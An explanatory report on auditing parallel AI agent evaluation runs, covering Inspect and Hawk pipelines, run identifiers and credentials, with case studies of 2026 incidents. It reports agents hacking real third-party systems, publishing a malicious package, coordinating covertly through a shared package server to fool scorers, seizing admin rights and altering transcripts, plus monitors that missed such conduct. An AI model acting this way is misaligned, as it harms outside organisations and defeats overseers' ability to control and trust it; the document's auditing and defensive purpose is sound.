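# How to keep every agent run auditable when evaluations run in parallel

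## What an evaluation run is and what it takes to audit one

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a command line, reading the results and choosing what to do next. AI developers and outside evaluators test agents by giving them tasks, such as repairing a bug or breaking into a practice server, and scoring the outcome. A *run* is an agent's single attempt at a task, from launch to score. The *transcript* is the ordered record of the run's prompts, model outputs, tool calls and results. Auditing a run means using the transcript and any other records to work out afterwards what happened.

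Audits rely on records because a finished run is hard to recover. Evaluation software normally deletes the environment the agent worked in, and running the agent again produces a different run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. When the same agent repeated the same task, its runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text. Setting the model's temperature to 0, which in theory makes its output repeatable, did not remove the variation.

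Much of the public detail about large evaluation pipelines comes from the documentation of two systems, Inspect and Hawk. Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework that the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released in May 2024 and uses for many of its own tests, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. It provides datasets, agents, tools, scorers and sandboxes, and UK AISI offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations with it.

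METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent evaluator, maintains Hawk, a platform for running Inspect evaluations in bulk on Amazon's cloud. Inspect provides the test. According to METR's *Inspect Hawk*, Hawk provides the machines, manages model credentials, stores the logs and keeps a database of results.

### Why evaluators launch thousands of runs at once

Part of the reason is that scores vary from one pass to the next. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, one agent made ten passes over the same 500 repairs and scored between 28.8% and 32.4%. Across their twelve set-ups, the gap between the best and worst pass was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, as large as many improvements that developers announce. They calculate that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 passes and a 1-point gain about 36, since halving the difference quadruples the number of passes needed. Thirty-six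 passes over 500 tasks are 18,000 runs for each system.

Evaluations also run in parallel to save time. The benchmark paper *CORE-Bench* (2024) describes 270 tasks with a two-hour limit each, which could take over 20 days one after another and took a little over two hours in parallel. Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee (2026), in *Pdb or Not to Be*, ran 500 tasks three times in each of four set-ups. Those 6,000 runs used about 21,900 hours of agent time, or 912 days, and finished in about three days, so about 300 agents were working at once. A developer with a release date a few weeks away can't do an evaluation of that size one run at a time. Single runs can also be long. According to METR's *Running Evaluations*, Hawk's credentials are meant to last, by default, through a run of up to 30 days.

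In a hypothetical evaluation, an evaluator tests 4 models on 200 tasks and repeats every task 5 times with each model. Inspect calls one task instance a *sample*, each repetition of it an *epoch*, and a batch of tasks, models and settings launched together under one configuration an *eval set*. This eval set contains 200 × 5 × 4 = 4,000 runs, each of which lasts about two hours and produces a 20 MB transcript. Run one at a time, they would take 333 days. With 500 running at once, they take about 16 hours and produce 80 GB of transcripts, and a run ends about every 14 seconds. The scale is realistic because Hawk would allow 480 sandboxes at a time with four models and default settings, and its standard ceiling is 500.

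### One run through the pipeline

All 4,000 runs start from the same configuration file, in which the evaluator names the tasks, agents and models. Hawk runs every combination. The third epoch of task 117 with model B, for example, differs from the other runs only in the task's text and files, the model and the epoch number.

Hawk's server checks who submitted the file and which models they may use. It then passes the job to Kubernetes, the scheduler, which decides which machine runs what and when. Each job gets two namespaces (separate areas of the cluster), one for the runner and one for the sandboxes, according to METR's *Architecture*. A job is a whole eval set, so run 117 shares its two namespaces with the other 3,999 runs. The cluster also serves other users' jobs.

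The *runner* is the trusted program that drives a run by calling the model, passing commands to the sandbox and writing the transcript. In Hawk, an eval set normally has a single runner for all its runs, which in the example would keep 500 live runs in memory. If it runs out of memory, all 500 stop together, and a person has to investigate and resume them.

When the model calls a tool, the tool's code executes in the runner's process, and only the commands that the tool requests go into the sandbox, as UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains. A web-search tool therefore still reaches the internet when the sandbox has no network access. An auditor who watches only the sandbox's traffic will miss the tool's requests.

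The *sandbox* is the container or virtual machine in which the agent's commands run. A *container* is a group of processes with its own file system and a restricted view of the machine. It ordinarily uses the host's *kernel*, the core program of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices and handles every other program's requests for them. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel. If an agent in an ordinary container finds a flaw in the host's kernel, every run on that physical machine is exposed.

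The sandbox is the stage that a run shares least with other runs. Inspect creates a separate sandbox for each sample, and on Hawk's Kubernetes clusters one sample's sandbox cannot reach another's over the network. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes two limits to this isolation. Many of Hawk's containers share a kernel unless someone requests a hardened runtime, and any traffic a task permits leaves through one public address that the whole deployment uses.

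An agent may also start *subagents*, which are further agents within the same run. Their actions are part of run 117, so the run's record must include them.

For each of the agent's steps, the runner sends a request to a model gateway, a server that forwards calls to the companies hosting the models. Hawk's gateway, Middleman, holds the companies' access keys, so no key enters a container that the agent controls. The gateway is a *shared service*, meaning anything that several runs use. Other examples are a package cache, which keeps copies of downloaded software, and an image registry, from which machines fetch the contents of containers. Requests from the 4,000 runs look much alike at the gateway because all the tasks in an eval set use one access token, as METR notes in its guidance on high-risk evaluations. By default, the gateway logs the user, the model, the token counts and the size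 of each message, but not its text, according to METR's *Security*.

When the agent stops, a scorer grades the result. The scorer is also code in the runner's process, and it may run tests inside the sandbox or use another model to judge the result. The score applies only to run 117, but every run of that test uses the same scoring code, so a bug in it can affect them all.

The log store comes last. In Inspect, a "task" is a complete test with all its samples, and Inspect writes one log file per task and model. If the 200 tasks in the example form one such test, the evaluator ends up with four files of 1,000 transcripts, each about 20 GB. (Hawk's documentation uses "run" much more broadly, so these would also count as four "runs".) An auditor can retrieve run 117 with the functions in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, using either its sample number and epoch or the unique code that Inspect gives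 each sample. Because the runner's storage credential covers the eval set's entire folder, a fault or compromise in that one process could damage all 4,000 transcripts.

In Hawk, the sandbox, its network rules and the transcript belong to the run, while the namespaces, the runner, the gateway token, the storage credential and the log files belong to the eval set. These boundaries separate one user's job from another's. They do much less to separate the runs within a job, and auditing a single run requires that separation.

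Other pipelines have similar parts but separate them differently. The platform in *Safactory* (2026) consists of a parallel scheduler, a layer of concurrent agents, a model gateway and a store for data and evaluation. The test harness in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) sends its logs to one central service and can run agents locally, in containers or on virtual machines. *CORE-Bench* gives every task its own virtual machine, and a manager machine downloads the results and then deletes the virtual machine. This separates runs more strongly than containers do. But the agent's program also runs on that virtual machine, so the agent can access any log written there until the manager collects it. Inspect, by contrast, stays outside the sandbox and sends commands in.

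### Six questions for a single run

Suppose an outsider, who neither launched run 117 nor built the pipeline, has only the records to go on. The run is auditable if that person can answer these questions:

1. What was run?
2. Who launched it, and with what permissions?
3. What did it do?
4. What did it reach over the network, and what left?
5. What did it share with other runs?
6. Is the record complete and unaltered?

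The usual published result is an average score, which can't be used to answer any of these questions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a table with one score per system leaves out the execution history behind each cell. The more runs an average covers, the less each one affects it. Model B has 1,000 runs in the example, so a single run in which the agent cheats moves its average by a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the ordinary noise between passes.

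Magnuson and colleagues encountered such a case. In an early run, an agent with shell access searched the code repository's history until it found the reference solution, then applied it. A copied solution passes the same tests as a fix the agent worked out itself, so the copying shows up in the sequence of commands but not in the score.

A log kept for the whole batch answers some of the questions about an eval set, but it does not fully answer any of them for run 117.

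The configuration lists what the evaluator asked for, which may differ from what ran. If the file names a software package without fixing its version, Hawk installs the newest version available at that moment, so an eval set that stops and later resumes could finish on different code. An auditor therefore needs a *provenance record* for the run itself, listing the model, code, images, data and settings that produced it and who launched it. The auditor also needs a *run identifier*, a unique label assigned at launch and included in every record the run produces. Without it, the auditor can't reliably gather the run's traces from the runner, the gateway and the network.

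The launcher can also change partway through. When a second person resumes a Hawk eval set under restricted credentials, the gateway attributes its later records to that person. The launcher's permissions matter in Hawk's other credential mode, where the runner holds that user's own access token. METR warns that if the user is an administrator, the evaluation's code can stop or delete other people's runs.

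The transcript is almost the only record of what happened in a run. Inspect can read just the header of a log file, which contains the settings and aggregate scores. This is convenient because full files can reach several gigabytes, and UK AISI's *Log Files* recommends it for users who need only the summary. But an organisation that archives only the headers loses the transcripts.

The network question is hardest to answer from a batch log. *Egress* is network traffic that leaves a sandbox, and *attribution* means tying an observed action, such as a network request, to the one run that caused it. If a website's owner reports an intrusion, which is a realistic prospect after the evaluation incidents of 2026, they can supply a time and an address. But the whole deployment shares that address, and 500 runs might have been live at that time. An *egress proxy*, a server outside the sandbox through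 which permitted traffic must pass, can make attribution possible if it records which run sent each request.

Sharing leaves even less evidence. A batch log may show that all the runs used the same gateway and package cache, but it usually will not show which runs were on the same machine as run 117 at the same hour, or whether an earlier run had altered a cached file that run 117 then read.

A batch log is only a partial check on completeness. An auditor can use it to find that three of 4,000 transcripts are missing, but not that the transcript of run 117 lacks its last forty minutes or that someone has edited it since.

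Auditing also requires reviewing the records. *Review coverage* is the share of runs whose records a person or an automated reviewer examines, and *detection lag* is the time between an event in a run and its discovery. If staff read 40 of the 4,000 transcripts, review coverage is 1%. If run 117 is not among the 40, a problem in it goes undetected until someone outside complains, and by then the records may no longer exist.

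## What investigators could and could not reconstruct in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity evaluations. Each company had to work out from stored records which runs had done this and how. Both had switched off the safeguards that normally stop their models from hacking, to measure what the models could do without them. They had relied on the test environments to keep the models off the internet, but in both cases the models reached it.

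The two investigations were hard for different reasons. Anthropic had to find a handful of runs, each acting alone, among a very large number, while OpenAI had to untangle the actions of more than a thousand runs that had worked together.

### Anthropic's search for runs with internet access

OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether anything similar had happened in its own evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By July 24 it had found three incidents across six runs.

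All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model had internet access, contrary to what it was told in the prompts, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose evaluation environment Anthropic was using. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Four runs attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, a model published a malicious package on a public software registry, where it stayed for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third incident, a model that could not reach its intended target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

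The earliest of these runs took place in April, three months before anyone at Anthropic knew of them. None of the three affected organisations had raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusion. Without the stored transcripts, the incidents might never have been discovered.

The list of 141,006 runs was incomplete. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. These came to light in August, while Anthropic was assembling material to share with METR, and contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January during another exercise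 from the same partner. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore treats the four incidents as one problem in the evaluation supply chain. Anthropic also partly blames the models' behaviour.

The missing transcripts had been in storage all along, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which runs had internet access. The intended settings didn't show this, because both companies believed these sandboxes had no connection. If each sandbox had attempted a test connection from inside at launch, with the result stored under the run identifier, investigators could have found those runs with a simple database query.

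Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as before, including training environments, subagent logs and many evaluations outside cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, so the total remains seven runs.

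The search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that the method works, although its designers already knew what those incidents looked like. The first scan would have missed any connection that left no address or similar sign in the transcript. Network logs can record a connection whether or not it appears in the transcript.

Anthropic says that it and Irregular could have reviewed network logs and transcripts more thoroughly. In a sandbox that should have no internet access, one successful outbound connection is enough to reveal the mistake, without anyone interpreting what the model was trying to do. Anthropic also says that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had time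 to raise an alarm.

At the time, few evaluations had live monitoring. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. A sample is unlikely to include seven particular runs out of so many.

Anthropic later tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the run missed the malicious package, because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as a simulation. An automated reviewer can therefore misjudge a run even when it has the whole transcript.

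In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models to behave as intended, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September and now thinks it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone.

Researchers restarted the models from points within the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious package, behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This kind of experiment requires the exact model as well as the transcript, so an organisation that might want to run one has to keep both.

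METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It gives METR access to Anthropic's employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### One package server for many OpenAI runs

OpenAI's evaluation environment gave each run its own container, without direct internet access. Agents installed software through Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog and hosted by OpenAI. OpenAI had designed its network controls to address risks including "insufficient attribution" of a model's network activity. But many runs used the same credential for Artifactory, according to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, so the server could not tell those runs apart by their login.

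The evaluation was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those 198 appear to be impossible. Agents that were stuck on such tasks explored their surroundings, noticed traces of other runs on the package server and began leaving messages there. OpenAI calculates that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the unsolved 198.

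The fullest public account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package server. About 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

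The agents were mostly looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Cooperation on this scale makes a single run difficult to audit on its own. On July 10, for example, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them for the other agents. An auditor with only a later run's transcript might see the credentials arrive in a message, but would need the earlier run's transcript to find out where they came from.

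Material that agents left on the server also remained there after their runs ended. On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation of a different model found some of this material and used it to regain administrator control of the server. In another case, agents replaced the server's stored copy of a trusted container image with their own version. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any other run had fetched the agents' version.

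### The warnings and the July repair

OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening. Its reconstruction dates the first file an agent wrote to the package server to April 20, and the first message to May 12. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

On June 27, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were exchanging messages through the package server. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

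Late on July 4, the agents used the server so heavily that it became unavailable. An alert on July 5 led responders to evidence that agents had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or its significance.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these episodes as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response. The June and July alerts came from infrastructure monitoring, which can detect a scan or an outage but not what the agents are trying to achieve. That was in their written reasoning, and OpenAI says its present system for monitoring that reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

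On July 5 and 6, OpenAI switched to a newly built package server. The company removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the routes that agents had used to gain administrator rights, and restricted the kinds of requests they could make. Evaluations resumed on July 7.

These changes closed the known route to administrator control, and the new server started without the old messages. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. But many runs still shared the server, which did not keep its users' activity separate. Wijk and colleagues note that the minimal permissions an agent needed to install packages also let it leave messages. The server software also had other flaws nobody had yet discovered. On July 8, agents reached the internet through the server again and set up a new message board.

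Removing the shared credential did not make the runs identifiable either. An auditor can separate runs in a server's log only if each run has its own credential or the log contains something else unique to the run.

### How OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence

The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

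On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs about five and a half hours after the alert. At that point they had no indication of a connection to Hugging Face.

Responders found the connection on July 20, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server during its investigation.

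The credentials, the account and the hostname linked the two sets of evidence, but they did not show which run had done what. Many runs used the server with that hostname. Hugging Face was in much the same position as the website owner in the example of run 117. Investigators needed the transcripts to trace the activity beyond the company to a specific run.

The records also matter legally. Axios reports that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and that other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents.

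### What METR and Redwood had to work with

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, the last of them in mid-August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free OpenAI API credits to analyse the data with AI models. Their main sources were a dump of about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which they reassembled into the 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' reasoning.

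The investigators could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They could not run the internal research model that had driven most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They therefore could not experiment with restarting it partway through a transcript, as Anthropic did with its own models.

During their first two visits, before they had the larger set of transcripts, the investigators worked with about 285 that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. To find out how much this set covered, they took random messages from the message board and tried to find the runs that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three. OpenAI traced six of the 15 in a more detailed search. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages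 and concluded that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. It selected these with a much simpler search for any ExploitGym run whose transcript contained the message board's location on the server. The investigators repeated their test and traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had written them. For nearly all the others, they found a likely author but not the action.

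This is the strongest check on completeness in either company's case because it compares two records made separately. The package server stored the messages and the evaluation system stored the transcripts, so a message with no identifiable author shows that the transcripts are incomplete. Anthropic had no second record of this kind to check its search against. In both cases, though, the gap was found because outsiders were going to examine the data.

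Even the larger set of transcripts was incomplete. Some transcripts stopped too early. In three cases, a message appeared between half an hour and three and a half hours after its likely author's transcript ended. Other activity disappeared when a container reset and the run returned to an earlier state. One agent found messages it had written before a reset and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets removed 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. Overall, they believe they had records of a bit over 90% of the agent activity on the board between July 7 and July 13.

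They also could not determine why many runs ended. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time, including all 11 that the investigators had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process killed them, but could have confirmed the cause if each run's record had included the reason it stopped.

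The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these within the available time and computing budget. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for instance by asking its machine for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off, and the test is weak evidence of accuracy in stretches with few known times. The estimates are precise enough for most of the timeline, but may not establish which of two runs acted first when they were seconds apart.

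The integrity of the records was also in doubt. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small alterations to roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, whereas OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Checking OpenAI's claims was outside the scope of the independent investigation. Wijk and colleagues also saw agents try to delete or edit message board entries, but saw no attempt succeed. They could not entirely rule out successful changes, because OpenAI copied the data on July 20, a day after agents had regained administrator control of the server.

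A typical transcript was too long for a person to read in full, and many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). So the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. In one case it missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and in another it reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

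The AI model used in the investigation also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception, but they are not confident they would have detected it. They also say that an investigation like theirs would not have been feasible in the time available without AI help. The figures from their message-tracing test deserve more trust than their account of the agents' motives, which relies more on the model's judgement.

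The investigators' conclusions cover only June 26 to July 13, the scope OpenAI set, and they saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt on July 6. That scope excluded the earlier message boards during training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

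### Incidents at other organisations

Other evaluators had similar incidents. On August 4, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic points out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. An auditor would therefore have to separate permitted actions from forbidden ones, since a connection alone would not be evidence of a violation. Axios reports that, according to Meta, one of its models also hacked a real-world system during pre-release testing. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) said on August 31 that it had no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

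The Anthropic and OpenAI cases are the ones with enough published detail to compare against the six questions for a single run:

| Question | Anthropic's four incidents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| What was run? | Yes, for the seven runs. The first list of runs with internet access was incomplete. | Mostly. Investigators identified two models but could not rule out a small contribution from others. |
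| Who launched it, and with what permissions? | Partly. Anthropic was responsible for the tests, but the runs had internet access that nobody had intended. | Partly. OpenAI researchers launched the runs, but agents later gained administrator rights that nobody had granted. |
| What did it do? | Yes, from the transcripts. The models' reasons remained open to dispute. | Mostly. Investigators had a bit over 90% of the activity on the message board, with estimated times. |
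| What did it reach over the network, and what left? | Partly. The transcripts contained the targets, but no one had noticed the open connection in the network logs. | Partly. Outside evidence led to a shared server, and only transcripts could link an action to a run. |
| What did it share with other runs? | Mostly. Anthropic found no coordination between runs, and all the exercises came from one partner. | Mostly, but only afterwards. Investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to an exact action, and some communication took place elsewhere. |
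| Is the record complete and unaltered? | Uncertain. The wider search found no further incidents of similar severity, but it relied on signs within the transcripts. | No. Some activity was missing, and agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts in places. |

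## Giving each run an identity and a record of its origins

The investigators of the 2026 incidents had plenty of stored evidence, but they spent much of their time working out which run each piece came from. A pipeline can avoid most of that work by giving each run an identifier and a record of its origins at launch.

### Identifiers from the eval set down

UK AISI's *inspect_ai.hooks* defines the identifiers that Inspect assigns at several levels. The eval set ID covers the whole batch and stays the same when someone resumes it. The run ID covers one invocation of the software, which may include many tests, so Inspect's "run" can be thousands of runs in the sense used here. The eval ID covers one execution of a test with one model. Within that execution, Inspect uses a sample number, an epoch number and a UUID (universally unique identifier), a random string it gives to each execution of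 a sample. An attempt number counts how often Inspect has restarted that sample's execution after an error.

The 4,000-run example has one eval set ID, four eval IDs and 4,000 UUIDs. Sample number 117 matches 20 runs, because four models each attempt it five times. Adding the epoch narrows this to four runs, one per model. A UUID identifies a single run by itself, so it is the best identifier to pass to other systems.

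In Hawk, a sample's UUID appears in several records. METR's *Debugging Stuck Evaluations* shows that the runner's messages about retried model calls start with the UUID, followed by the task, sample number, epoch and model. When tracing is on, an auditor can use the UUID to retrieve a timeline that combines the runner's record of each model call with the gateway's. Hawk's egress proxy writes the UUID on each line of its log, and extra files from a run go into a storage folder named after the UUID. Scores are part of the sample's record, which includes the UUID. Hawk rejects imported logs from other software if any sample lacks one.

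Sandboxes need a second identifier. Kubernetes runs containers in groups called pods, and a replacement pod can have the same name as the one it replaces, but each pod gets a UID that Kubernetes doesn't reuse. According to METR's *Web Viewer*, Hawk matches its processor and memory readings to pods by UID, so a new sandbox never shows the usage of the one it replaced.

An identifier also has to fit the strictest system that stores it. According to METR's *Eval Set Config Reference*, Hawk limits eval set IDs to 43 characters and allows only lowercase letters, digits and hyphens, because of Kubernetes' rules for namespaces. Inspect's UUIDs can contain capital letters, which Kubernetes allows in a pod's labels but not in its name. If one system shortens the UUID or changes its case, an exact search for the original will fail.

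Some records lose the identifier along the way. Inspect can notify other programs of events through *hooks*, which are pieces of code that it calls at set moments. The hook for model usage receives the eval set, run and eval IDs but no UUID. A cost monitor that relies on it can total the tokens for model B's 1,000 runs but can't say how many run 117 used. (The transcript does have that figure.)

Hooks can also mislabel records. Inspect creates one instance of each hook and shares it among all runs in the process. If the hook keeps "the current run" in a single variable, another run can overwrite that variable before the hook finishes writing. UK AISI advises developers to store this information separately for each UUID.

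### A failed attempt, a retry and two subagents

Suppose run 117 starts at 14:00. At 14:10 the agent sends a request to an outside website that the task allows. At 14:40 the sandbox runs out of memory and crashes, and Inspect restarts the sample. The second attempt starts two subagents and finishes at 15:50. Only the second attempt gets a score, so the two attempts count here as one run.

| Identifier | First attempt | Second attempt | Subagent A | Subagent B |
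|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eval set | 7f3k | 7f3k | 7f3k | 7f3k |
| Sample and epoch | 117, 3 | 117, 3 | 117, 3 | 117, 3 |
| UUID | nQ4v | nQ4v | nQ4v | nQ4v |
| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sandbox pod UID | p1 | p2 | p2 | p2 |
| Agent | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 |
| Parent agent | none | none | a2 | a2 |

When a run is retried, its UUID must stay the same so that one search finds the whole run. The attempt number, pod UID and agent identifier must change. Inspect keeps the UUID and changes the attempt number, but many records contain only the UUID, so the auditor has to use timestamps to separate the two attempts.

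The bigger problem is that Inspect doesn't keep all of the first attempt's events. It keeps the error that caused the retry, but the saved events go back only to the last model call before that error, according to UK AISI's description of the log format. For run 117, that might be the last minute before 14:40. If the website's owner later complains about the request at 14:10, the proxy log will link it to run 117, but the run's transcript won't show why the agent sent it. The auditor couldn't even rule out that the proxy log had labeled the request with the wrong run.

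A hook can save the missing events as they occur, since Inspect calls hooks for each event and at the start and end of every attempt. The data for a single event doesn't include the attempt number, so the hook has to store that number when the attempt starts.

Inspect can also retry a failed test by re-running its unfinished samples. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* says that this creates a new log file and leaves the old one in place. Eval sets automate these retries, but UK AISI's *Eval Sets* lists cleaning up the log files of failed runs as a feature. Evaluators can keep these files with the "no-retry-cleanup" option, described in UK AISI's *inspect eval-set*.

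Retries can distort scores too. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time and crashes the other half. With one retry, its measured success rate rises from 50% to 75%, although the agent is no better. UK AISI recommends checking whether the results of retried samples differ significantly from the rest. This check requires a reliable count of attempts.

Inspect's hook identifiers don't include one for subagents, but auditors can tell subagents apart by *spans*, which are records of timed operations. Each span has its own ID and its parent's, so the spans form a tree. Some coding agents also label their model calls. OpenAI's Codex, for example, sends a thread ID and a parent thread ID in request headers, and Hawk's gateway stores both. These IDs can show which agent started which, but any program could send the same headers with false values.

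### Labels and verified identities

A program writes its own label, while a verified identity requires another component to check evidence that the program can't choose. Hawk's system for human approvals has both. When someone approves an agent's tool call in a browser, the runner writes their name in the run's log. But a person who connects another way can send any name, so METR treats the server's record of the signed-in account as the authenticated one.

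Labels from the runner are fairly reliable because an agent in a sandbox can't normally alter them, though the task's own code can, since it runs in the runner's process.

Hawk has a stronger check for storage credentials, which its *token broker* issues. The broker must make sure that a runner asking for access to an eval set's folder belongs to that eval set. METR describes these steps:

1. Kubernetes places a signed token in the runner's pod and renews it regularly. The token names the pod's service account (an identity that Kubernetes gives to programs) and is valid only for the broker.
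2. The runner requests credentials for a particular job. It sends the launcher's access token, which shows what that user may do, along with the Kubernetes token, which shows which job is asking.
3. The broker checks the signature on the Kubernetes token against the cluster's public keys.
4. It works out which namespace and service account the requested job's runner should have, and compares them with the ones in the token.
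5. It confirms that Kubernetes issued the token for a particular pod.
6. If everything matches and the user has permission, the broker issues temporary credentials for that job.

Without this check, a runner with a powerful user's token could ask for another eval set's credentials and gain access to its files.

By default, though, when the Kubernetes token is missing or wrong, the broker logs a warning and counts the failure but may still issue the credentials if the user has sufficient permissions on all the results involved. In enforcing mode, the broker refuses, and it sometimes tells the runner to try again because the cause may be temporary.

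METR advises operators to check the number of failures before switching to enforcing mode, which would turn each failure into a refusal. Most failures have innocent causes, such as a configuration error, but a mismatch does not, because it means that a program requested a job whose token it did not hold. Hawk can raise an alarm the first time this happens. Runs with Hawk's restricted credentials need a matching token in every mode.

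The broker validates the token without checking with Kubernetes that the pod still exists, so a stolen copy can work for up to an hour. The token also identifies only the job, which in the example covers all 4,000 runs.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for program identities, allows finer distinctions. A SPIFFE identity looks like a web address and can include a path such as "eval-set/7f3k/run/nQ4v". In SPIRE, the standard's reference implementation, a program requests its identity from a local service. The service examines the calling process, including its pod and namespace, looks for a matching entry registered by an operator, and then issues a short-lived certificate or token.

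Both SPIFFE and Hawk's check rely on what the platform can observe. SPIFFE could give every sandbox its own identity, since each is a separate pod. It couldn't distinguish the model calls of 500 live runs that share one runner process, because the platform detects only one program. To distinguish those calls, the runner would have to obtain a separate token for each run, or the evaluator would have to give each run its own process.

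### Why shared credentials destroy attribution

A server's log usually records which credential came with a request. If 500 live runs share that credential, it can't by itself identify which run sent the request. OpenAI's package server had this problem. Timestamps and network addresses may narrow the list, but many runs in a busy pipeline do similar things at the same moment.

Hawk's database audit has the same limit. METR doesn't audit reads made through the Hawk server's shared database login, partly because the login can't show which user read what. METR relies on the server's own log of user requests to trace those reads to users.

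A shared credential also makes it impossible to revoke one run's access without affecting the others. Hawk uses a shared token for downloads from public GitHub repositories, and any run that holds the token can cancel it. Other runs' downloads then fail until the broker detects the cancellation, which can take five minutes. For private repositories, the broker issues a new token for each request. That token can only read one repository and expires after an hour. The broker logs the job, the repository and the reason it allowed the request.

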